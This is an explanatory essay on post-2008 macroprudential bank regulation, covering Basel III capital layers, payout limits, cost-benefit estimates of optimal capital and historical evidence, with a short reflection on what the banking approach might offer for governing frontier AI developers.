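# Macroprudential Bank Regulation as a Model for Governing AI Under Unpredictable Crises

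## Bank capital and the rules adopted after 2008

Macroprudential regulation aims to keep the banking system as a whole working when many banks lose money at once. Governments and central banks built most of it after the financial crisis of 2007–09, largely through an international agreement called Basel III. The agreement requires banks to fund themselves with enough of their owners' money to survive large losses, including losses from causes that nobody has thought of. People who want to govern advanced artificial intelligence face a similar difficulty, because they must prepare for some accidents that no one can yet describe. The bank rules are among the most developed attempts to prepare for such events by regulation.

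### From mortgage losses to a banking crisis

The crisis started with home loans in the United States. Lenders had made many mortgages to subprime borrowers, people with weak credit histories, and banks in several countries held securities built from those loans. House prices fell and borrowers began to default. These losses alone should have been survivable. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US central bank during the crisis, said in a speech that subprime mortgages outstanding in 2007 came to well under $1 trillion, and the potential losses on them to hundreds of billions (Federal Reserve, 2012). He added that world stock markets sometimes lose more on paper in one day than subprime mortgages lost in the whole crisis, with no obvious harm to the economy.

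Officials knew that house prices could fall. In a passage that the research firm Wrightson reproduces, Bernanke recalled that prices were already falling when he took office in 2006. But policymakers misjudged the consequences. They were guided by the collapse of internet company shares a few years earlier, which had also destroyed a great deal of paper wealth but caused only a mild recession.

Bernanke (2013) distinguished triggers, the particular events that set off crises, from vulnerabilities, the existing features of the financial system that magnify any shock. The vulnerabilities he named were high leverage, complexity, links between firms, and maturity transformation, which means borrowing short-term to lend long-term.

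Banks' lack of capital caused much of the damage in the 2008 crisis. Capital, or equity, is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners, and it absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. Hannoun (2010), then deputy general manager of the BIS, said in a speech, *The Basel III Capital Framework*, that many banks had common equity of as little as 1 to 3% of their risk-weighted assets before the crisis.

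A bank's thin capital also matters to other banks. Suppose a bank with assets of 100, capital of 3 and borrowings of 97 loses 1, leaving it with capital of 2 and assets of 99. To restore its 3% ratio of capital to assets without raising new capital, it must sell about 32 of assets and use the proceeds to repay debt, which shrinks its assets to about 67. If it had started with capital of 10, it would need to sell only 9 of assets after the same loss to restore its 10% ratio. Heavy sales push prices down, so other banks that own the same securities record losses, and some of them have to sell too.

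Short-term borrowing made the process faster. According to Bernanke's testimony, reported in RTTNews' *Bernanke*, some of the largest global banks and the shadow banking system (firms that do much of what banks do without taking deposits) had come to depend on it. A lender who has lent for a week can decline to lend for another, and a bank that cannot replace the money must sell assets even if it is solvent. Fear of default was also enough to cause losses. Hannoun noted that only about a third of the losses banks suffered through their trading partners on derivatives (contracts whose value depends on other prices) came from defaults. The other two thirds came from markdowns as those partners looked less creditworthy.

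The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central bankers and bank supervisors that writes international standards, gave much the same account in its new agreement. *Basel III* (2010) attributed the severity of the crisis mainly to excessive leverage, a decline in the amount and quality of capital, and too few liquid assets. Governments and central banks eventually had to supply money, capital and guarantees on an unprecedented scale. Outside help of this kind, available once a bank's own buffers are exhausted, is called a backstop, and in 2008 it exposed taxpayers to large losses.

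Experts could not agree on the causes of the crisis even after it had happened. *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, by Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, three dissenting members of the official US inquiry, listed ten essential causes, including a worldwide credit bubble and a housing bubble. It therefore seems optimistic to base a system of regulation on identifying the causes of the next crisis in advance.

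### Known odds, unknown odds and two aims of regulation

A lender with thirty years of records on similar borrowers has a sound basis for estimating how many of them will default next year, though the estimate may be wrong. Economists, following Frank Knight's 1921 work, call this risk. They call it uncertainty when nobody has a sound basis for the odds, or when nobody has thought of the event at all. In 2007 banks had figures for the chance that a given mortgage would go unpaid, but nothing comparable for the chance that short-term lenders would stop lending to banks in several countries within the same few months.

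The Basel Committee wanted the reform to make banks able to absorb shocks "whatever the source", and it cited the "unpredictable nature of future crises" as a reason for every country to strengthen its banks. Capital suits that purpose because a bank can use the same equity to cover losses from bad mortgages, a rogue trader or a pandemic.

Capital absorbs losses whatever their cause, but regulators still have to decide how much is enough, and that requires a kind of forecast of how large losses might be. Hannoun described the Basel III level as set to absorb the types of losses seen in crises like the last one. The reformers therefore still relied on history to estimate the size of the next shock, though they had stopped trying to guess where it would come from.

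The rules adopted after 2008 also widened the aim of regulation. Older, microprudential rules aimed to keep each firm safe, while macroprudential rules aim to keep the whole system stable. These aims can conflict. Selling assets after a loss is prudent for one bank, but when fifty banks do it in the same week, prices collapse and all fifty are worse off. Systemic risk is the danger that one failure, or one shock shared by many firms, disables the whole system. A paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington that is generally critical of macroprudential policy, gives the usual economic case for it: a heavily indebted firm makes its lenders and trading partners less safe without compensating them, and easy credit tends to encourage more easy credit, so a boom leaves the system weaker when a shock comes.

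The same paper points out that supporters of the policy have never fully settled its purpose. Some want to smooth the ordinary swings of credit, and others want only to prevent rare disasters. A tool that does one well may not do the other well, and preventing disasters is the goal that matters for unpredictable crises.

### Capital, leverage and risk weights

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from its owners. The bank lends this money out along with the money it borrows, so "holding" capital does not mean keeping cash in a vault. Suppose a bank has assets of 1,000, with 945 funded by depositors and other lenders and 55 by the owners. If the assets lose 5.5% of their value, the owners have nothing left, and any further loss falls on the lenders. Leverage is the ratio of assets to capital, here about 18 to 1.

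Assets differ in how likely they are to lose value, and since the first Basel agreement of 1988 regulators have tried to allow for this. Each asset gets a risk weight, the bank multiplies the asset's value by the weight, and the sum is the bank's risk-weighted assets. (Banks also add amounts for trading and for operational failures such as fraud, which can be left out here.) Hannoun's speech gives some weights from the standard scale in force before Basel III: zero for the debt of the highest-rated governments, 20% for loans to highly rated companies, 35% for home mortgages and 100% for loans to companies without a rating. The bank with assets of 1,000 might hold them like this:

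| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds of highly rated governments | 250 | 0% | 0 |
| Loans to highly rated companies | 150 | 20% | 30 |
| Home mortgages | 200 | 35% | 70 |
| Loans to unrated companies | 400 | 100% | 400 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 500 |

The measure that matters most in the rules is the CET1 ratio:

CET1 ratio = Common Equity Tier 1 ÷ risk-weighted assets

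Common Equity Tier 1, or CET1, is the highest-quality capital, essentially common shares and profits the bank has kept. If all 55 of this bank's capital is CET1, its CET1 ratio is 55 ÷ 500, or 11%.

The weights are meant to measure risk, but Hannoun found that they were only weakly related to losses in the crisis. Mortgages, top-rated securities built from pooled debt, and claims on highly rated banks all had low weights and caused heavy losses, while stakes in hedge funds, with a weight of 400%, caused relatively small ones. The safest-looking slices of some pooled securities had a weight of 7%, so under the old total requirement of 8%, a bank needed capital equal to only 0.56% of their value. Low weights may also have encouraged banks to concentrate on the same supposedly safe assets. Between 2004 and 2009, the total assets of the world's fifty largest banks grew faster than their risk-weighted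 assets.

At the peak of the crisis, many people lost faith in the risk-weighted ratios that banks reported, as the Basel Committee's *Basel III* (2017) acknowledged. Markets compared banks by simple leverage instead, according to a later speech on the BIS website. Regulators kept risk weights, but they raised the weight on those pooled securities from 7% to 20% and later limited how far a bank's own models can reduce its total risk-weighted assets. Under the Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements*, that total may not be less than 72.5% of the figure that the standard method gives. In the Committee's example, a bank that calculates 76 with its own models and 140 with the standard method must use 101.5.

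### The layers of Basel III

The Basel Committee has no power to make law. According to the BIS, its members came from 27 countries and territories in 2010, a body of central bank governors and heads of supervision endorses its standards, and the Committee then monitors whether members adopt them. A standard binds banks once their own country writes it into its rules. The US federal regulations (eCFR), for example, contain a 3% leverage requirement for certain large banks, which matches the Basel figure, and a national requirement of 4%. A separate organisation, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), coordinates financial reform internationally. Since November 2011 it has published an annual list of banks whose failure would threaten the world economy, as its *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025) recounts. The Basel Committee devised the scoring method for the list.

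A bank's CET1 must be at least 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets at all times. (Two broader measures, Tier 1 capital and total capital, have minimums of 6% and 8%.) The minimum alone is not much use in a crisis, because a bank cannot use that 4.5% to absorb losses and carry on as before. Only capital above the minimum can be used this way.

Every bank is therefore expected to keep a capital conservation buffer of a further 2.5%, all of it CET1, which brings the normal CET1 requirement to 7%. Banks hold this buffer at all times, not only after a warning. Hannoun estimated that the old common equity requirement, nominally 2%, was equivalent to only about 1% for an average international bank under the stricter new definition, which makes the increase roughly sevenfold.

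The countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB) is an extra capital requirement that a national authority raises in good times and can cut in bad times. The Basel Committee's *Buffers above the regulatory minimum* sets its range at zero to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. The authority is supposed to raise the buffer when credit is growing too fast for safety, a judgement that has its own guidelines and problems. The rules deliberately allow cuts to take effect faster than increases. Banks get up to twelve months' notice of an increase, but they can use the capital released by a cut as soon as the authority announces it.

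A bank's CCyB also depends on the countries where it lends. If 60% of its private lending, measured by credit risk charge, is in a country with a 2% rate and the rest is in a country with a rate of zero, its CCyB is 1.2% of all its risk-weighted assets. Members of the Committee must apply one another's rates to their own banks, up to 2.5%. Otherwise, a foreign bank could undercut local banks in a market where the local authority was trying to slow lending.

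The largest and most interconnected banks face an additional capital surcharge because their failure would do the most harm to others. The Committee scores each bank on its size, complexity, cross-border business, links to other firms and how hard it would be to replace, then uses the score to assign it to one of five bands. The surcharges for these bands are 1%, 1.5%, 2%, 2.5% and 3.5%. The top band was empty when the Committee designed the scale, and it serves to deter banks from growing into it. If one does, the Committee will add a band above it with a surcharge one percentage point higher.

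The top band was still empty in the list of global systemically important banks published on 25 November 2026. The list had 29 banks, with JPMorgan Chase alone in the 2.5% band, according to the Chinese business outlet 第一财经 (*2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布*, 2026). France's BNP Paribas moved up to 2% and Japan's MUFG moved down to 1% (Walker, *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief*, 2026). Under the Basel requirements, JPMorgan needs 9.5% capital before any CCyB.

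All of these layers depend on risk weights, which had just failed, so the Committee added a leverage ratio that does not use them. The Basel Committee's *Leverage ratio* requires Tier 1 capital to be at least 3% of total exposures, including commitments that do not appear on the balance sheet. Tier 1 capital is CET1 plus a few other instruments that absorb losses while a bank is still running. According to a companion chapter from the BIS, globally important banks must add half their surcharge to this minimum, so a 2% surcharge raises it to 4%.

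The leverage ratio ignores how risky each asset is, which helps when risk weights are set too low. It requires capital of 3 against 100 of those top-rated pooled securities, whereas the old risk weight required 0.56 and even the corrected one requires only 1.6. But a bank whose binding constraint is the leverage ratio needs the same capital for a government bond as for a stake in a hedge fund, so it has less reason to choose the bond. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements* notes that leverage requirements bind increasingly often, and that some critics object to them because they weaken the incentive to hold safer assets. Neither measure is safe alone, because risk weights fail when risks are misjudged and a flat ratio fails when banks respond to it by taking more risk per unit of assets.

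A bank with enough capital can still run short of cash. The BIS's *Overview of Basel III and related post-crisis reforms* describes two liquidity standards that address the short-term funding problem of 2008. One requires banks to keep enough liquid assets to meet sudden withdrawals, and the other requires them to fund long-lived assets from stable sources. Supervisors also run stress tests, which calculate how much capital a bank would have left after a specified severe scenario.

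### Automatic limits on dividends and bonuses

Under Basel III, a bank whose CET1 ratio falls into the buffer range can go on lending and trading as usual, but it may pay out only part of its earnings, and the permitted part shrinks as the ratio approaches the minimum. The limits cover dividends, share buybacks and discretionary staff bonuses. Without a penalty for using the buffer, it would soon disappear because shareholders would ask for the money. Banning its use altogether would just turn it into a higher minimum.

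The conservation buffer, the CCyB and any surcharge form a single range above the 4.5% minimum, which the rules divide into four equal parts. A bank whose capital falls in the lowest quarter must keep all its earnings. In the quarters above, it must keep 80%, then 60%, then 40%. Above the range, these rules don't limit payouts. A bank that wants to pay out more than its quarter allows must raise capital equal to the excess from private investors.

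The rule responds to banks' behavior during the crisis, when, according to Hannoun, they kept paying dividends and bonuses even as their capital ran down. Each bank had a reason to keep paying, since one that cuts its dividend while its rivals don't appears to be in trouble. The Committee calls it unacceptable for a bank with depleted buffers to use payouts to signal strength, partly because other banks may copy it, and together they then pay out the most when they should be saving. An automatic limit should weaken the signal, because when the rule requires a cut, investors learn little from it beyond the bank's capital ratio, which they can already see.

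Supervisors have discretion to set a deadline for a bank to leave the buffer range. The Committee does not want banks to operate inside the range in ordinary times merely to win business from more cautious competitors. It also does not want limits so harsh that banks treat the top of the range as the real minimum.

### A worked example

The bank described earlier has assets of 1,000, risk-weighted assets of 500 and CET1 of 55. In this example, it is not on the list of globally important banks, it lends only at home, and its national authority has set the CCyB at 2%. The example ignores the other minimum ratios. It also holds risk-weighted assets at 500 throughout, although in reality they would change as loans went bad and left the books.

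The bank needs 4.5% + 2.5% + 2% = 9%, or CET1 of 45. It has 55, a ratio of 11%, so its payouts are unrestricted. It then loses 20, which reduces CET1 to 35 and the ratio to 7%. The bank is still well above the 4.5% minimum and remains open, but it is now inside the buffer range.

| Share of earnings the bank must keep | CET1 ratio, CCyB at 2% | CET1 ratio, CCyB at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.5% to 5.625% | 4.5% to 5.125% |
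| 80% | above 5.625%, up to 6.75% | above 5.125%, up to 5.75% |
| 60% | above 6.75%, up to 7.875% | above 5.75%, up to 6.375% |
| 40% | above 7.875%, up to 9% | above 6.375%, up to 7% |
| No limit | above 9% | above 7% |

At 7%, with the CCyB still at 2%, the bank may pay out at most 40% of its profit. Its owners will want to escape this limit, either by raising 10 of new capital in the middle of a slump or by shrinking the bank. With capital of 35, the bank would have to cut its risk-weighted assets by 22%, to about 389, to reach 9%. If many banks shrink, businesses and households lose credit, and the forced sales of 2008 begin again in a milder form.

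The authority then cuts the CCyB to zero. The requirement drops to 7%, equal to the bank's ratio, so the bank is no longer under pressure to shrink. The payout limit loosens but still applies. A ratio of exactly 7% is in the top quarter of the smaller range, so the bank must keep 40% of its earnings until its ratio rises above 7%. This seems sensible, because the bank continues to rebuild its capital without having to reduce its lending.

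This depends on the authority having raised the CCyB beforehand. Suppose it had left the CCyB at zero and the bank had kept the same margin of two percentage points above its requirement. The bank would have started at 9%, with CET1 of 45. The same loss would leave 25, or 5%, which is half a point above the minimum and in the lowest quarter of the conservation buffer, where the bank must keep everything it earns. The authority would have no CCyB to release. The Cato Institute paper notes that US regulators introduced the CCyB in 2016 and still had it at zero in March 2019. Some authorities have since adopted a positive neutral rate, which keeps the CCyB above zero even when they see no danger.

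The Cato paper argues more broadly that macroprudential tools assume officials can recognise a threat and act on it quickly, when crises are extremely hard to predict and officials have every reason to wait for more information. It adds that banks still have too little capital and that expected bailouts still encourage them to borrow. The point about timing is a good objection to the CCyB, which officials have to raise before a crisis, but it has much less force against the conservation buffer and the leverage ratio, which apply whether or not anyone sees trouble coming. It therefore supports larger fixed requirements and less fine-tuning.

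A frontier developer, meaning a company that builds the most capable AI models, could, like a bank, cause harm through events that nobody foresaw, and much of that harm could fall on people with no stake in the company. Capital helps a bank withstand unforeseen shocks because the bank's losses, whatever their cause, end up as a sum of money that one pool of equity can cover. Some AI harms would also amount to sums of money that a developer or its insurer could pay. But a strong balance sheet would not make events such as the theft of a dangerous model, or the loss of control over one, harmless. The banking approach can help with such events only if someone can specify what a developer or a government would hold in reserve instead of money, and how to tell beforehand whether there was enough of it.

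## Economic models of holding reserves without a forecast

Because equity absorbs losses whatever their cause, economists can estimate how much capital banks need without knowing what will cause the next crisis. If banks together have capital equal to 10% of their risk-weighted assets, the chance of a crisis this year is roughly the chance that their total losses exceed 10% of those assets. A regulator therefore needs to know how often losses of each size occur, but not which events could cause them.

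Deciding how much to hold in reserve is easier than forecasting a crisis, but it is still hard because the losses that matter are rare, which leaves few past cases to count. The models also express every loss as a share of output, which makes little sense for a loss from which there is no recovery.

### Safer banks against dearer loans

More capital makes crises rarer, but it may also make loans dearer, because shareholders expect a higher return than depositors do and banks may pass the difference on to borrowers. Dearer loans mean less investment and slightly lower output. The usual rule is to keep adding capital as long as

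fall in the yearly chance of a crisis × cost of a crisis > yearly output lost to dearer lending

and to stop when the two sides are equal.

The Basel Committee's *An assessment of the long-term economic impact of stronger capital and liquidity* (2010) supplies numbers for this. With capital at 7% of risk-weighted assets, about the average before the reforms, the Committee put the yearly chance of a crisis in any one country at 4.6%. At 8% the chance fell to 3.0%. The Committee's middle estimate of the cost of a crisis was 63% of one year's output, counting losses in all later years. The eighth point of capital is therefore worth about 1.6% × 63%, or 1% of output a year, and it costs 0.09%. Each further point is worth less:

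| Capital ratio raised | Yearly chance of a crisis afterwards | Gain if a crisis costs 63% of output | Gain if a crisis costs 19% of output | Cost of dearer loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% to 8% | 3.0% | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| 8% to 9% | 1.9% | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 9% to 10% | 1.4% | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 10% to 11% | 1.0% | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 11% to 12% | 0.7% | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 12% to 13% | 0.5% | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
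| 13% to 14% | 0.4% | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

(Gains and costs are percentages of yearly output. Small mismatches come from rounding.)

The regulator should stop raising the capital ratio at 13% if a crisis costs 63% of a year's output, and at 10% if it costs 19%. The 19% figure is the median of studies in which the economy eventually returns to its old path. Studies that allow for permanent damage have a median of 158%, and with losses that large, the benefits of extra capital still exceed its costs at a ratio of 15%, the highest the Committee examined. The Committee gave this case less weight because a very long slump may have other causes. Even a permanent 3% fall in output adds up to 63% of a year's output at the Committee's discount rate of 5%.

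The other inputs are uncertain too. The Committee based its crisis frequency on 1985 to 2009, when a country had a crisis every 20 to 25 years. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) cites a later database in which a typical rich country is in a systemic crisis one year in 43. Halving every probability in the table would lower the stopping point from 13% to 11%. For costs, the Committee used the median of thirteen economic models, whose estimates ranged from 0.02% to 0.35% of output per percentage point of capital.

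Banks should hold more than 7% capital under all three estimates of the cost of a crisis, but the best level varies with the estimate. Under the 63% estimate, stopping at 8% loses about 1.1% of output a year compared with the best level, while going to 15% loses only 0.04%. This is a good reason to err on the high side, but only if crises do lasting damage. Under the 19% estimate, which is for crises without lasting damage, 15% is a worse mistake than 8%.

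### A higher answer from two centuries of data

Miles, Marcheggiano and Yang (2011), in *Optimal Bank Capital*, applied the same rule and arrived at 16 to 20%. They estimated the chance of a crisis from almost 4,500 yearly changes in income per head in 31 countries, with some records going back to 1821, rather than from past banking crises. They assumed that banks' risk-weighted assets lose value in proportion to national income, and they defined a crisis as a loss that wipes out the banks' equity. Under these assumptions, a 15% fall in income would cause a crisis in a banking system with capital below 15% of its risk-weighted assets.

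Many of the largest falls in the data came from wars and political turmoil, which had little to do with banking. Including them is appropriate because the next shock may have little to do with banking either. Falls of more than 15% occurred about once every 80 years in a given country. Under a normal distribution, the bell curve that many risk models use, they would occur once every 600 years.

The two studies differ most in how much protection a point of capital must buy to be worth having. With the Basel Committee's middle figures, it must cut the yearly chance of a crisis by at least 0.14 percentage points (0.09 ÷ 63%). In the central case of Miles and colleagues, about 0.03 points is enough. They put the cost of a point of capital at roughly 0.04% of output a year and the cost of a crisis at about 140% of a year's output, partly because they discounted future losses at 2.5% and not 5%.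 (The two studies also define capital and risk-weighted assets somewhat differently, so their ratios are not exactly comparable.)

One of their results was an optimum of 47%. It assumed a 0.7% yearly chance that income would collapse by 35%, and capital so cheap that guarding against even that was worthwhile. They set the result aside because nobody knows the true odds of such a collapse. This seems reasonable, but it means that the models give the least guidance about the rarest and worst events. The problem would be more severe for anyone who tried the same calculation for AI accidents, because they would not have two centuries of records to start from.

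Regulators have used such estimates without following them exactly. In 2015 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee set a benchmark for Tier 1 capital of about 14% of risk-weighted assets. According to *The FPC's assessment of bank capital requirements*, this was below other estimates of the optimum, largely because the committee expected other reforms to provide some of the protection. The committee cut the benchmark to 13% in December 2025. David Aikman and John Vickers, who helped to design the UK rules, argue in the podcast *The Bank of England's capital mistake?* (2026) that there was no compelling economic reason for the cut. In a later discussion, which the Bank summarised in April 2026, some participants thought that greater uncertainty called for at least as much capital as before, while others thought that the banks' performance in recent shocks justified less. Surviving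 a few moderate shocks is weak evidence of how banks would cope with the once-in-80-years losses on which the higher estimates depend.

These studies look for a single level of capital that applies at all times. *The positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (Muñoz and Smets, 2025) presents a model that justifies both a fixed requirement and a releasable buffer on top of it. The authority builds up the buffer gradually when it expects banks' interest margins to widen, so it still has to forecast margins but does not have to recognise a coming crisis.

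### What equity costs society

*Fallacies, Irrelevant Facts, and Myths in the Discussion of Capital Regulation* (Admati, DeMarzo and colleagues, 2013) argues that shareholders would require a lower return if banks replaced debt with equity. The paper responds to bankers' usual objection that equity is expensive. Shareholders may want 15% a year when lenders accept 5%, so using more equity seems certain to raise the cost of every loan.

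Their argument starts from a theorem that Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller published in 1958. Shareholders in a highly indebted bank want a high return because losses fall first on a small amount of equity. If the bank doubles its equity and keeps the same assets, the same losses are spread over twice as much equity, so each share is about half as risky and investors should accept a lower return. Without taxes, guarantees or similar distortions, the lower return exactly offsets the larger amount of equity, and the bank's average cost of funds does not change.

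Miles and colleagues tested this on large UK banks between 1997 and 2010. With assets at 30 times capital and a safe interest rate of 5%, they estimated that shareholders required 14.85% and that the bank's funds cost 5.33% on average. If the bank halves its leverage to 15, the outcome depends on how far the theorem holds:

| Assumption | Return shareholders require | Average cost of funds |
|---|---|---|
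| Shareholders want the same return as before | 14.85% | 5.66% |
| Estimate from UK banks | 12.6% | 5.51% |
| The theorem holds exactly | 9.9% | 5.33% |

On this estimate, the fall in the required return offsets about 45% of the extra cost. Two other methods gave offsets of 75% and nearly 100%. The Basel Committee had used the assumption in the first row. Admati and colleagues criticised that assumption, although the Committee had described its cost figures as close to an upper bound.

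Debt also has advantages that the theorem leaves out. Banks can usually deduct interest from their taxable profits but not dividends, and they borrow cheaply when lenders expect a government rescue. Admati and colleagues accept that losing these advantages would cost banks money, but argue that it would cost society little, because the government receives any extra tax a bank pays and taxpayers already bear the risk of having to fund a rescue. They also explain that shareholders resist raising equity, even when it would make the bank more valuable, because much of the gain goes to existing lenders, whose loans become safer.

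They concluded that requirements far above Basel III would have little or no social cost. In a comment to US regulators, Admati (2024) still called it misleading to suggest that banks have "enough" or "too much" equity.

Banks have shifted towards arguing that other things besides capital should count as protection. The Financial Services Forum, a trade body for the largest US banks, points out in *A holistic look at large bank capital* that regulators now also require those banks to issue debt that can absorb losses if they fail. Counting this debt, the Forum puts its members at the high end of the optimal range in a Bank of England study. Such debt should make a failure less costly for taxpayers, but it absorbs losses only when a bank fails, so it does little to keep a weakened bank from selling assets or cutting its lending before then. A more serious worry, which the Basel Committee also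 raised, is that stricter rules may push risky lending to firms that the rules do not cover. The Modigliani–Miller argument does not resolve this worry, because a bank that loses a subsidy may also lose customers, even if the subsidy was bad for society.

### Simple ratios and hidden risk

All these estimates rely on risk weights. In their 2012 speech *The dog and the frisbee*, Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's head of financial stability, and his colleague Vasileios Madouros argued that finer weights can make regulation worse. The title refers to a dog that catches a frisbee by running so that the angle of its gaze stays roughly constant, without solving any equations of flight.

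Their main reason for preferring simple rules is to avoid over-fitting. An analyst who fits a model with many adjustable parts to a few past cases will mistake accidents of those cases for patterns, and the model will then predict badly. In one study they cite, investors who divided their money equally among all available assets did better than those who used a standard formula to balance risk and return. The formula needed more than 250 years of monthly data to do better than the equal split. Regulators have far fewer banking crises to learn from, yet the Basel agreement grew from 30 pages in 1988 to 347 in 2004.

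Haldane also found that the leverage ratio and measures based on market prices predicted bank failures better than risk-weighted measures and models that combined many indicators (Bank of England, 2012).

One objection to a crude ratio is that it rewards hidden risk. The leverage ratio predicted bank failures when few regulators enforced one, but it may predict them less well once it binds and gives banks a reason to prefer riskier assets. Haldane's speech describes a precedent, in which banks exploited the five blunt risk weights of the 1988 agreement and finer weights followed. Kwak (2012) notes, however, that supporters of simple rules consider them harder to game than complex ones. Haldane's results strongly support having a leverage ratio, but they give less support for relying on it alone.

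### Losses that the system creates for itself

The way banks adapt to a ratio is one case of a broader problem. Danielsson and Uthemann distinguish exogenous risk, which analysts can measure from past prices, from endogenous risk, which arises from the way firms react to one another. Rules can set off forced sales like those of 2008. If a rule makes every bank sell when recent price swings grow, a small fall in prices makes them all sell, and the swings grow further. Data from a calm period would not include the resulting losses. Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that an authority that judges the whole system's stability from past data will probably be seriously misled. They add that crises are almost bound to surprise authorities, because authorities would have prevented the ones they saw coming.

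This complicates the cost-benefit rule, because the probabilities in the Basel Committee's table come largely from banks operating under the old rules, and banks may behave differently under new ones. The Committee considered that banks might respond to higher requirements by taking more risk in undetected ways. Each point of capital would then add less safety, so reaching the same level of safety would take more points. Endogenous risk therefore makes the right amount of capital harder to calculate, but it doesn't justify thin buffers, especially since a bank with more equity has less need to sell when others are selling.

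*Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) proves that a dense network of loans between banks absorbs small shocks but spreads large ones. In a simplified example of a small shock, ten banks each have spare capital of 2, one of them loses 11, and any bank that fails passes the rest of its loss to the banks that lent to it. If the first bank borrowed equally from the other nine, each of them loses 1 and survives. If each bank borrowed only from the next one in a ring, the remaining 9 falls on a single lender, and five banks fail, including the first, before the loss is fully absorbed.

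If the first bank loses 29, more than the system's 20 of spare capital, each of the other nine banks in the dense network loses 3 and fails. If the ten banks formed two separate groups of five, the other group would be unharmed, but lenders outside the banking system would bear more of the loss. More capital raises the size of the loss at which the dense network becomes harmful rather than protective, but a large enough loss can still exceed that threshold.

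Kress and Zhang (2024), in *The Macroprudential Myth*, argue that regulators have done too little about connections between firms. They class the core capital rules, liquidity requirements and stress tests as mainly microprudential, because these focus on individual firms and largely leave out how firms affect each other. They class the surcharge on the largest banks and the countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB) as almost macroprudential. They consider only two of the reforms they review fully macroprudential: limits on how much a bank may lend to any single counterparty, and central clearing, which puts a common intermediary between the two sides of a trade.

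They accept that the reforms made finance safer, and a well-capitalised bank does protect its neighbours somewhat, since it is less likely to default on them. But their criticism also applies to some of the economics behind the capital rules. Miles and colleagues in effect treat all banks as one bank with a single pool of equity, so their figure of 16 to 20% would be the same whether ten banks were linked in a ring, linked in a dense network or split into two separate groups.

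## What happened to banks that held more capital

The Basel Committee and Miles and colleagues had to assume how often banks lose large sums and how banks respond to rules. Economists can check some of those assumptions against what banks have done, but the evidence has two weaknesses that better data cannot remove. Banking crises are rare, and capital levels are not randomly assigned to banks. A bank may hold a lot of capital because its managers are prudent, or because its business is risky and its supervisor insisted. Either fact would also affect how the bank fares in a crisis.

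### The losses in earlier crises

Dagher, Dell’Ariccia and colleagues (2016), in *Benefits and Costs of Bank Capital*, asked how much capital banks would have needed in past crises to absorb all their losses themselves. Writing for the International Monetary Fund, they took the share of loans that had gone bad at the peak of each crisis and converted it into a capital ratio:

capital ratio = (bad loans × share lost on each − provisions + 1%) × (total assets ÷ risk-weighted assets)

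Provisions are amounts a bank has already deducted from its profits to cover expected losses, and the 1% is a safety margin. If bad loans reach 18% of assets and banks lose half of what those borrowers owe, the loss is 9% of assets. Subtracting provisions of 1.5% leaves 7.5%, and adding the margin brings the capital needed to 8.5% of assets. The total assets of US banks averaged 1.75 times their risk-weighted assets, so the capital needed is about 15% of risk-weighted assets.

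That ratio would have covered the losses in 85% of the 28 crises studied in OECD countries, which are mostly rich. More capital would have helped much less, because the remaining crises were extreme. If banks lose three quarters of each bad loan, as US banks have in some downturns, rather than half, they need about 23% for the same coverage. The resulting range of 15 to 23% overlaps the 16 to 20% that Miles and colleagues derived from two centuries of national income data. The overlap is somewhat reassuring because the methods have little in common, although plausible changes to the inputs move the answer by several percentage points.

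The 28 crises were also not all independent. At least 19 began in 2007 or 2008, and Finland, Norway and Sweden all had theirs in 1991. The 85% mostly reflects how much losses varied between countries during a single worldwide crisis, so it is a poor estimate of the chance that 15% will be enough next time.

Dagher and colleagues then tried a method that does not rely on loan losses. For each country with a crisis between 2007 and 2013, they added the capital banks had in 2007 to the capital the government later put in. They assumed that governments put in just enough to make the banks viable, in which case capital of 15 to 17% would have avoided three quarters of the public rescues.

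A capital ratio of 15% in 2007 would have made government capital unnecessary for about 55% of the large US banks in the sample and 75% of the European ones, while a ratio of 23% would have been enough for nearly all of them. The US figure probably understates the benefit of capital, because some banks may have taken government money they did not need. The US government offered the money on attractive terms so that accepting it would not mark a bank as weak.

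Poorer countries have had larger bank losses. Across all 105 crises in the data, capital of 15 to 23% would have covered the losses in only about half. But poorer countries also have smaller banking systems relative to their economies, so the remaining losses would usually have been affordable. In 80% of crises outside the OECD, they would have been at most 3% of national output.

These figures describe the capital banks have when a crisis starts, not the legal requirement. Banks usually hold more than they are required to, so Dagher and colleagues think the requirement could be lower than these figures. The figures also leave out any effect of capital on banks' behavior. Owners with more of their own money at stake may make fewer bad loans, in which case banks need less capital. Government help in these crises probably kept the recorded losses down, which would make the figures too low,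 and this error seems at least as important.

### Faster recoveries, but not fewer crises

Capital helps a bank absorb losses in a crisis, but it may not make crises less common. Jordà, Richter and colleagues (2021), in *Bank Capital Redux*, assembled bank balance sheets for 17 countries from 1870 onwards and found no association between higher capital and a lower risk of a banking crisis. Countries with better-capitalised banks did recover faster from crises, as lending picked up more readily.

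The first finding is hard to reconcile with the cost-benefit studies. The Basel Committee had estimated that raising capital from 7% to 8% makes crises about a third less likely, and an effect that large should be visible in 150 years of data.

The historical finding does not refute the models, because more capital could make crises rarer without the long record showing it. Investors and supervisors tend to demand more capital when banking looks dangerous, so high capital and high danger can occur together even if the capital helps. The financial system also changed enormously between 1890 and 1990, which makes the two periods hard to compare. Banks' capital fell from around 30% of total assets in the late nineteenth century to below 10% after the Second World War, while central banks and deposit insurance took over part of its role. The claim that more capital makes crises rarer therefore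 rests more on theory than on the long record.

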